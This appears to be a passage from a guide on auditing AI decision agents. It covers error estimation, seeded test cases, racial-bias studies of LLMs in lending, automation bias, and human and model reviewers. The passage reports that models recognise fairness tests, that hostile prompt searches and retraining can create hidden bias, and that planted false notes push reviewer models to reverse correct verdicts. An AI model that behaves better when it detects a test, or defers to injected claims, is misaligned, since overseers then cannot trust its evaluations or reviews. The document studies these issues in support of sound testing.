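A blind second decision measures disagreement, and some disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose she catches 90% of the wrong dismissals in the bug-report example but also objects to 5% of the correct ones. She will object to 18 of the 20 wrong dismissals and 32 of the 640 correct ones, or 7.6% of all dismissals. The team might conclude that its agent makes more than twice as many wrong dismissals as it does.

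If the team knows the reviewer's own error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true error rate = (share she objects to − share of correct dismissals she objects to) / (share of wrong dismissals she catches − share of correct dismissals she objects to)

In the example, this gives (7.6% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or about 3%. Small errors in the 5% figure change this estimate a lot. If she actually objects to 6% of correct dismissals, the estimate falls to about 2%, and if she objects to 4%, it rises to about 4%. The claims experts in *InsClaimBench* disagreed on about 9% of yes-or-no judgements even with detailed written rules. When experts disagree that often, more reviews will not reliably distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

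A company can learn more from disagreements between reviewers and the agent by having two people decide the same cases independently. If they disagree with each other as often as with the agent, the policy may be unclear and the agent may be no worse than its reviewers. A third person can settle the disputes, but that decision will also be a judgement call when the policy gives no answer. A second model is cheaper than a human checker, but it may share the first model's mistakes.

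A second decision also cannot supply evidence that was never in the file, such as the neighbours' lost parcels in the case of the six refunds.

Reopening a dismissed bug report reveals more than rereading it, because developers can reproduce the failure and ask the owners what they intended. This takes more time, so the team may be able to do it for only a small random sample. A quicker check is to look for dismissed reports that describe behaviour the team later changed. Some of these reports will describe bugs that the agent wrongly dismissed, but in other cases the owners simply changed their minds.

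### Seeded test cases

A seeded case is one with a known answer that the company mixes in with the real ones. A software team could submit reworded reports of confirmed bugs, and a lender could submit invented applications that its policy requires it to approve. Out of 200 seeded bugs, the agent in the example would dismiss about 20. From that, the team could estimate its 10% error rate on real bugs to within about four percentage points, without searching hundreds of dismissed reports for mistakes.

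A company can also test its reviewers by seeding their workload with dismissals known to be wrong and others known to be correct. It can then estimate the two error rates used in the correction formula.

The company has to create realistic cases and make sure they never trigger real payments, bans or code changes. The results apply only to the kinds of cases it creates. To estimate how common wrong decisions are among real cases, the company must also know how many cases of each kind it receives. A model may also recognise a public bug report from its training data or detect that a file looks artificial.

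A seeded case needs an answer that experts agree on, so this method works best when the rules and facts already settle the case. For example, a team could seed crash reports to test whether its agent recognises an obvious bug. Before the team could seed the report about empty rows, the owners would have to decide whether the program should keep them.

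## Tests for discrimination and what they can establish

Unlike a seeded case, a paired test doesn't require a known answer. The tester submits copies of a case that differ in only one attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. People may disagree about whether the freelance translator's income is "stable", but her name should not affect the decision.

### How a paired test works

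The method comes from research on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan used fictitious job applications in which the applicant's name signalled race. For a loan agent, the test has five steps:

1. The tester collects realistic loan files and removes the applicants' names and any other direct clues to their group.
2. The tester picks names that most people associate with one group or another.
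3. The tester makes a copy of each file for each name and changes nothing else.
4. The agent decides each copy in a new session, so that it cannot compare them.
5. The tester subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's.

gap = approval rate with group A's names − approval rate with group B's names

Since both groups have the same files, the gap estimates the average effect of the names on the decision, not the difference in approval rates between real groups, whose incomes and debts may differ.

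Suppose the agent approves 560 of 1,000 files under group A's names and 548 under group B's, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. It approves 30 files only under A's names and 18 only under B's. If the names had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about one time in nine, so this test is inconclusive.

Some of those 48 decisions may have changed for reasons unrelated to race, because an agent sometimes decides the same case differently from one run to the next. A placebo test, which compares two names from the same group, shows how often that happens. If 45 of the 1,000 decisions also change in the placebo test, most of the 48 changes are probably due to this inconsistency.

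A paired test cannot detect harm from a criterion on which both copies match. If the agent marks down applicants with variable incomes, and one group's incomes vary more, that group will get fewer loans even though the agent treats both copies in every pair the same. Regulation B's effects test formerly covered this kind of harm.

### Racial gaps in older models' loan decisions

Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six copies of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2024, revised August 2025). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to approve or refuse each loan and choose an interest rate.

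In the main experiment, the application stated the applicant's race. Other experiments used names that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as Black or as white, or placed the applicant in the city with the highest or lowest share of Black residents in the state. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo treated Black applicants compared with white ones, or applicants in one city compared with those in the other. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

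| Signal of race | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points lower | 35 basis points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 10 basis points higher |
| City | No significant difference | 6 basis points higher |
| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | No significant difference | 14 basis points higher |

The 8.5-point gap was roughly equivalent to taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. Gaps were wider for weaker applications. A Black applicant with a score of 654 would pay about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years on an average loan. Yet when Bowen and his co-authors asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate, it answered that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics.

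The instruction to use no bias was a single sentence added before each question. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%.

The researchers repeated the stated-race experiment with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta available in April 2024. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five recommended fewer approvals. One of the other three approved every applicant. Claude 3 Opus answered only 74% of the prompts that described a Black applicant but nearly all of those that described a white one. A tester who discarded unanswered prompts would miss that difference.

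The study also compared the recommendations with how borrowers later repaid, using 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores. When GPT-4 Turbo did not see the borrower's race, it recommended rates that were 30 basis points higher on average for Black borrowers, but differences in credit risk explained most of that gap. When it did see race, a gap of 43 basis points remained after the same adjustment, Bowen and colleagues report in conference slides from January 2026. They found no significant racial difference in late payments and argue that charging Black borrowers more was therefore unlikely to maximise profit. But the late-payment comparison was imprecise, because its margin of error was about eight percentage points and only about 10% of all borrowers had paid late.

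Cook and Kazinnik tested five open-weight models from the summer of 2024 on 197 simulated applicants (*Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, 2024, revised June 2025). One version of the prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race. A fuller version added income, loan amount, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. A third replaced the applicant's race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. The table shows how many more basis points the models charged Black applicants, or Howard graduates.

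| Model | Credit score and race | Full profile and race | Full profile and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Command R favoured Black applicants by almost one percentage point with the short prompt and penalised them with the fuller one. The university version's results are hard to attribute to race alone because almost all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

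With the full profile and stated race, the models changed the interest rate for 17% to 42% of the applicants. An irrelevant change of wording might also have altered some of those rates, so the average direction of the changes is better evidence of discrimination than the number of applicants affected. With the short prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more when told it was a white loan officer and 37 basis points less when told it was a Black one.

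Cook and Kazinnik adjusted the models' internal calculations to counteract the influence of race, which cut the gaps by a third on average and by up to 70%. They doubt that instructions such as "use no bias" are enough, because these may hide a bias without removing it.

Human lenders are an imperfect benchmark. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that applicants' observable risk explains most of the racial difference in US lenders' refusal rates. A gap of one to two percentage points remains, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of it. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was much larger when the prompt stated the applicant's race, but about the same size when only the name differed.

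### A test of five newer models

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tests whether the form of the question determines the result, using 40,726 requests sent to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests for charitable aid one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

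Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field they combined 12 profiles with 40 pairs of first names and surnames. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. They planned 36 tests, one for each comparison in each field and response format.

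About two of the 36 differences would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. None of the differences met it. The reversal did not appear either.

The results still contain hints of a difference. On the five-point scale, loan applications with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with white names (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074), which would have counted as significant if this had been the only test. An advantage this small would rarely change a decision, but it is in the opposite direction from the difference the older models showed.

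A test that finds no discrimination may be too weak to detect it. To check, the researchers planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis recovered a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. In the lending rankings, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 rank positions, about twice the 0.067 found in the charity study. A penalty as small as the charity study's could therefore exist in lending without being detected, but extra data ruled out a penalty of that size in hiring.

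An application's position in the list had a detectable effect. The first of the four applications gained 0.11 rank positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049. These estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is larger, so the title's claim that the audit decides the verdict is stronger than the evidence supports.

Twelve profiles per field cover few financial situations, no matter how many names a tester combines with them. Names were also the only signal of race, and the researchers did not check how strongly each model associated them with a group. In most of the tests, the models had reasoning switched off and could answer only with a number, whereas an agent may work through a whole file. When the researchers enabled reasoning for two models in the hiring tests, the small advantage for Black names almost disappeared.

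### When a model recognises the test

If a model detects a bias test, it may behave better than it would when making real decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what each had been for. When a request contained four applications that were identical except for names signalling race, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time in their own words, and every time when they chose from a list of purposes.

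The models also gave all four identical applications the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they called those requests bias tests just as often, so the ties do not show that the models were behaving well because they were being observed. A tie between identical files therefore does not show how a model would treat a Black and a white applicant whose files differ.

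The researchers also disguised the test by putting four applications of different quality in each request. They rotated the names so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. When models described these requests in their own words, they called only 2% of them bias tests. When they chose a description from a list, they picked "bias test" for 70%, but they also picked it for 74% of disguised requests that contained no racial contrast. Offering "bias test" as an option evidently led many models to choose it.

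Lenders usually decide applications one at a time. Models never described a request with a single application as a bias test in their own words, so they may be less likely to recognize tests in this format. A prompt that states the applicant's race is more conspicuous. When Claude 3 Opus declined to answer such prompts, it often objected to including race.

### Racial signals inside a model

If bias can be hidden, as Cook and Kazinnik worry, a model might pass a paired test and still be unsafe. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined this possibility with Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, is a preliminary draft and gives their own views rather than those of the Bank of England, where both are researchers. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Gemma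 approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

The researchers then looked inside Gemma, which processes text in 48 layers, each producing a long list of numbers for the next. At each layer, they subtracted the numbers for the white name in each pair from those for the Black name, then averaged the differences across pairs. The size of this average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

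A model has to represent a name to read it, so an internal difference does not by itself show bias. The difference here was also small, about 1% of the size of the model's internal numbers in both a middle and a late layer, so much of its growth between those layers reflects the growth of all the numbers.

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference could affect decisions by multiplying it and adding it to the model's calculations for 32 approved applications with white names. Adding it in the middle layers at 40 times its natural size turned almost all the approvals into refusals. A difference taken from a late layer and added in a middle one had to be multiplied only ten times to do this, though it was larger to begin with. Subtracting the difference from the calculations for refused applications with Black names produced few approvals.

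As a placebo, they repeated the experiment using differences between names from the same racial group, and the effect was much smaller. But these differences were themselves smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a weaker intervention. A placebo as strong as the original intervention would have been a stricter check.

Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also treated the pairs equally. Under the intervention, however, Qwen's decisions were easiest to change for applications with Black names, and Llama stopped giving coherent answers.

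The intervention shows that racial information inside Gemma can change a mortgage decision if someone amplifies it far beyond its normal strength, which no applicant's name would do. An experiment more relevant to lenders used an automated search for instructions that never mentioned race but made Gemma approve fewer applicants with Black names. In four searches, the most effective instructions produced approval gaps of about 2, 8, 22 and 28 percentage points on new applications. Retraining a tiny fraction of the model's parameters also created a large gap.

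The search was deliberately hostile, and a lender is unlikely to write such instructions by chance. But lenders revise prompts and retrain models, so a test of the original version may miss a bias that appears later. A paired test of the revised version could catch it without anyone looking inside the model.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Signal of race | Decision | Treatment of Black applicants |
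|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Eight available in April 2024 | Stated race; also names and cities for one model | Approval and interest rate | Higher rates from all eight, fewer approvals from five |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Five available in July 2024 | Stated race or university | Mainly interest rate | Higher rates from all five with a full profile |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Three open-weight models | Names | Approval | No detectable difference |
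| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five current in 2026 | Names | Rating, approval and ranking | No difference that met the stricter standard |

These studies don't show that newer models have stopped discriminating, because none of them gave the same loan prompt to the older and newer models. Llama 3.1 8B appears in two of them. It charged Black applicants 59 basis points more with one prompt and 5 more with another, and it treated Black and white names equally when it only had to approve or refuse. Since the model was the same, the prompt, the signal of race and the type of decision must also affect the results.

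GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was more than six times as large when the prompt stated the applicant's race as when it gave only a name. Studies that use names are therefore likely to find smaller gaps, and they need more data to detect them.

The type of decision tested also matters. The older models' most consistent bias was in the interest rates they recommended, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not test. A model can recommend slightly worse rates for many applicants without refusing any of them.

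Research on other decisions is also mixed. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a hiring test of 11 models that gave women and racial minorities slightly higher ratings. In *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026), none of six models treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt contained full information, but three did with other prompts. Most of the gaps in that study concerned claimants whose gender was non-binary or unspecified, whom a test of only men and women would have left out.

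The two studies of older models therefore justify withholding an applicant's race from a loan agent and testing how the agent responds to proxies for race. They do not show that a lender's agent discriminates in 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran's results make large name effects unlikely for the five models and the prompts they tested, but do not show that any lender's system is free of discrimination. Tripathy and Buckmann give lenders a reason to repeat a test whenever the prompt or model changes.

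### Building a defensible test

A lender should first decide how large a gap it needs to detect, because that determines the number of files. If changing the name alters 3% of decisions, measuring the gap to within one percentage point takes about 1,150 pairs. Most pairs should come from different files, and many of those files should be borderline, since a name is unlikely to change the decision on an excellent or hopeless application. If the lender includes more borderline files than it normally receives, it has to weight the results to match its usual mix of applications.

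Testing should cover every kind of output the lender uses. An agent that approves loans, sets interest rates and ranks files for review needs a separate test of each, with the order of the files rotated. Unanswered requests and referrals to a person count as outcomes too.

Each group must also get the same mix of files. Vohra and Ravikiran found that one additional test in their own study didn't meet this condition. Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower after a change of wording, but this was because the study's schedule had paired them with weaker applications. The difference almost vanished when they compared the same applications.

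The lender can test whether its analysis would detect a disparity by planting one in the data. It could take a copy of the test results, change approvals to refusals for 2% of the files with Black names, and check whether the measured gap grows by about two percentage points. If it does not, a finding of no gap is weak evidence that there is none.

When an agent compares applicants side by side, the test files should differ in quality, as they did in the disguised test. When the agent decides one application at a time, the lender can mix test files with ordinary ones and keep copies of the same file well apart. Both kinds of test should include placebo pairs.

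Finally, the lender should test the whole workflow. A test that gives a model a list of income, debts and credit score skips the stage at which an agent reads bank statements, where *MortarBench* found that a sender's name could change how models classed a deposit. It also misses effects of writing style, such as those in the complaint experiments. To test for the error that kept one applicant's $6,000 from her sister from being counted, the lender would change only the sister's name on the bank statement and run the full process on both copies. It should compare the verified funds as well as the final decisions, because an applicant with more savings would still have got the loan despite the same error.

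## Review by people and by other models

Companies rely on reviewers, who may be people or other models, to correct individual decisions, such as one applicant's refusal. A paired test can't do this, though it can show that an agent treats applicants with some names worse on average. How many errors reviewers catch depends on when they see a case, what information comes with it and how much time they have.

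### Where companies place the reviewer

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Time per case | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves every decision | The file and the agent's recommendation, before the customer hears anything | Short, because every case needs her approval | She can change it before it takes effect |
| She decides referred cases | Only the cases the agent found doubtful | Longer | She makes the decision herself |
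| She samples cases afterwards | Closed cases, ideally with the agent's decision hidden | As long as the sample size allows | She can reopen a case, but the decision has already taken effect |
| She hears appeals | Contested cases, with the customer's reply and any new evidence | Depends on the backlog | She can reverse the decision if the company gives her the authority |

ING's mortgage employees approve every decision. Suppose another lender receives 400 applications a day and has five reviewers, each with seven hours for files. If they also approve every decision, each file gets about five minutes. If the agent refers one case in ten and decides the rest, each referred file gets more than 50 minutes, but nobody checks the other 360 for mistakes the agent made with confidence.

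Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search:

chance of finding an error within t minutes = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an existing error. If κ is ten minutes, a five-minute review catches 39% of errors and a 50-minute review catches 99%. The formula assumes that a reviewer with enough time will find any error. That assumption fails for the call-centre note in the freelance translator's file, because nothing in the file connects the note with the refusal.

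In this model, checking is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate exceeds κ / (c − R), where c is the time lost to a missed error and R is the time needed to repair one, both in minutes. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, c is 600 and R is 10, so the threshold is about 0.85%. A reviewer who knows the agent's true error rate and budgets her time by it will let through errors in about 0.85% of cases whether the agent errs in 2% or 20% of them, because she spends less time checking a better agent. A lender that buys a better agent may therefore save reviewing time long before its customers see fewer wrong decisions.

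A reviewer who overestimates the agent will check too little. Lijo tested this with a language model that reviewed briefs containing figures from company filings. Given the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer passed no wrong figures. When he gave it a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment used a single model and is not direct evidence about people.

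### How often people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag.

Wrong advice that seems to come from an AI can greatly reduce accuracy, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product did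 not exist, so the study measured trust in supposed AI advice, not the performance of a real system.

Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. The scores cover all six cases, so the gap was probably larger on the three with planted errors.

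AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they do not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI would usually get them wrong. In one of their five experiments, participants declined to answer 35% of the questions when they had no AI advice and 1% when the advice appeared automatically. Paying them ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised these shares to 39% and 7%. In another experiment, without payments, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

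Underwriting is very different from film trivia, but a loan reviewer also needs to recognise when she knows too little. She might ask the translator for another year of accounts if she had no recommendation in front of her, but may never consider asking if the screen already shows "refuse" with a reason.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to lending. It involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers saw 12 pairs of loan applicants, chose one from each pair to lend to, and earned money according to what a chosen applicant repaid. Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men.

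The generic model gave discriminatory advice. The researchers warned participants who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as other participants followed the fair model's. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. The participants were professionals, but the models were conventional ones, not language models, and the loans were small sums in an online game.

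### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A company can ask reviewers to make their own decision before it shows them the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38.

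The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but this percentage cannot be compared with the radiologists' results, which cover only cases with wrong advice. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The order of opinions does not always matter. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians using a language model customised for collaboration scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources when the model gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. The gap between 9.9 and 6.8 could be due to chance. These are overall diagnostic scores, so they don't measure how often clinicians caught the model's mistakes.

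Seeing a model's findings can also make reviewers agree with one another. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a review of 120 AI-generated advertisements. Reviewers who saw a model's findings about how the product looked accepted 75% of them, but only 46% of the model's flags were correct when measured against labels from people who had not seen the findings. One reviewer, who had marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, marked 59% of scenes when they were visible, close to the others' 64%. A company that counts agreement among its reviewers as evidence that the agent is right should therefore check whether they all saw the agent's answer before deciding.

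### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often require human oversight of algorithms to prevent errors like these. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that a person be free to depart from the machine's advice, and others require "meaningful" oversight.

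Green argues that bans on solely automated decisions, freedom to overrule the machine and requirements for "meaningful" oversight all fail to protect people reliably. An agency can satisfy a ban by adding a person who approves everything. Freedom to overrule does not help if people use that freedom badly. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. "Meaningful" oversight usually requires reviewers to understand the system and avoid depending on it. But explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, as the experiments on persuasive rationales found, and automation bias persists after training.

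Second, he argues that a rule that does not work can be worse than no rule. It reassures the public and helps officials justify a system they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. It also shifts blame from the managers who chose the system to the employees who operate it. A lender whose agent misjudges irregular incomes could likewise blame the employee who approved the refusal of the translator's loan, although she had five minutes and saw only the agent's summary.

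Green opposes letting agencies' algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the system.

### When human review improves decisions

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of people who had little reason to check the system's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and three other studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the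 US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public did. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

This is a serious objection to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but expertise is not enough to make oversight reliable. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced of the radiologists reading mammograms.

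The design of the review also affects whether people catch an agent's errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. Correcting the agent should therefore take no more effort than agreeing with it.

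Warnings about particular cases may help more than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who had already received AI training. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the same physicians saw both the benchmark accuracy and the signal, the trial does not show which one helped.

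Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make decisions worse by overturning correct ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

w × c > (1 − w) × f

where w is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 decisions are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of them removes 20 errors. If she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19, and the review achieves almost nothing. If she overturns only 0.5%, she adds about five. Seeded cases can measure both rates.

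There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. *Better together*, an analysis of oversight under the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy among the dimensions of fairness. In a case study of lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG concludes that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A loan officer can ask the translator why one month was so poor and learn something that was not in the file, but the conversation is of little use to her if the officer cannot change the outcome.

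Green's critics have good evidence that some reviewers improve some decisions. That evidence does not justify assuming that review works in general, so a lender would still need results for its own reviewers, working with their usual files and deadlines.

### Discord's review step

In July 2026, the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned thousands of users (Washenko, 2026, *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*). Some had posted harmless images with grid patterns, such as chessboards or inventory screens from the game Minecraft. According to GMX, chief technology officer Stanislav Vishnevskiy put the total at about 8,200, with roughly 8,000 banned since May and 200 over the previous weekend. The company's own statement gave 8,200 for the earlier period alone, with the 200 weekend bans on top.

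Discord's software flags images by comparing them with known harmful material. This matching produces false positives, so staff are supposed to review each flagged image before Discord takes action. During the review, the system should only pause the user's uploads. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes Discord's explanation that a bug banned users' accounts instead and also stopped the bans from being lifted automatically.

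LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* reports that the fault bypassed human review. Discord's wording could also mean that staff reviewed the images, found them harmless and did not know that the accounts remained banned. In either case, the bans took effect before anyone had confirmed a violation.

The Discord case shows that a company can have a sensible rule for human review and fail to apply it for about two months. The flags came from image matching, so the case is not evidence about the judgement of language models, but the software that carries out an agent's decisions could have the same fault. A simple safeguard would be to compare the list of bans with the record of completed reviews each day and investigate any ban that has no review. Discord said it had restored every affected account, though some users disputed this.

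### A second model as reviewer

A second model catches fewer of an agent's mistakes when it makes many of the same ones. Suppose the agent and the second model are each wrong on 100 of the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, about ten will overlap, and the second model will disagree with about 90 of the agent's 100 wrong decisions. If 60 overlap, it will disagree with only 40, and the other 60 will appear better supported because both models agree on them.

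Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This weakens the hope that better models will make better independent reviewers.

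If the only options are "approve" and "refuse", two models that are both wrong must agree, so the 60% figure does not apply. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same file. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers related evidence from 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

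Adding more models to a review does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

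Pooling works better when the reviewers search for errors instead of voting on a decision. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate as more systems joined. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The loan agent also made an omission when it left a $6,000 deposit out of an applicant's funds, so a second model might miss the error unless it worked through the bank statement itself.

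These results support using a second model to find reasons for a closer look, but they give much less support for treating agreement between two models as confirmation. The re-check of dismissed bug reports suggested the same.

### When the same system hears the appeal

Suppose the agent that refused the translator a loan also decides her appeal, and she sends no new evidence. If the agent always makes the same decision on her file, the appeal cannot succeed. If it would approve her 10% of the time, she has a 10% chance. Ten appeals would give her a 65% chance of at least one approval, so such a system would benefit persistent abusers most.

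New evidence can make an appeal to the same system worthwhile. If the courier admits losing the parcels, the agent that closed the customer's account may well reopen it. But this only helps when the agent lacked facts. A customer who objects to how the agent interpreted "abuse" still has to appeal to the system that produced that interpretation.

A different model may not be independent either if it sees the first decision. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that reviewed other agents' work and could use tools to check it. In one example, a reviewer queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. When the researchers added a false note that an expert had already found the work incomplete, the reviewer confirmed the same 200 rows and failed the work anyway.

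A single note of this kind led reviewers to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by two Claude models, the reviewer investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two models changed correct verdicts more often when they had taken more steps to investigate.

On four of the five sets of tasks, notes falsely reporting failure did more damage than notes falsely reporting success. The tasks mostly involved software with checkable results, but if the finding holds for customer accounts, a file marked "abuse confirmed" would be especially hard to appeal. Notes attributed to another language model had less influence than notes attributed to an expert, but their influence was still substantial. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect of false notes but did not remove it, and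 they also made reviewers ignore some notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

A company that uses a model for appeals should therefore have it reach a provisional decision from the evidence and the customer's reply before showing it the original verdict. The same precaution would help people who hear appeals.

### What European law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their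 view and contest the decision.

Article 22 still applies to a decision when its human reviewer is only nominal. Green cites European guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and British guidance that rubber-stamping does not count. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant information, not only the agent's recommendation.

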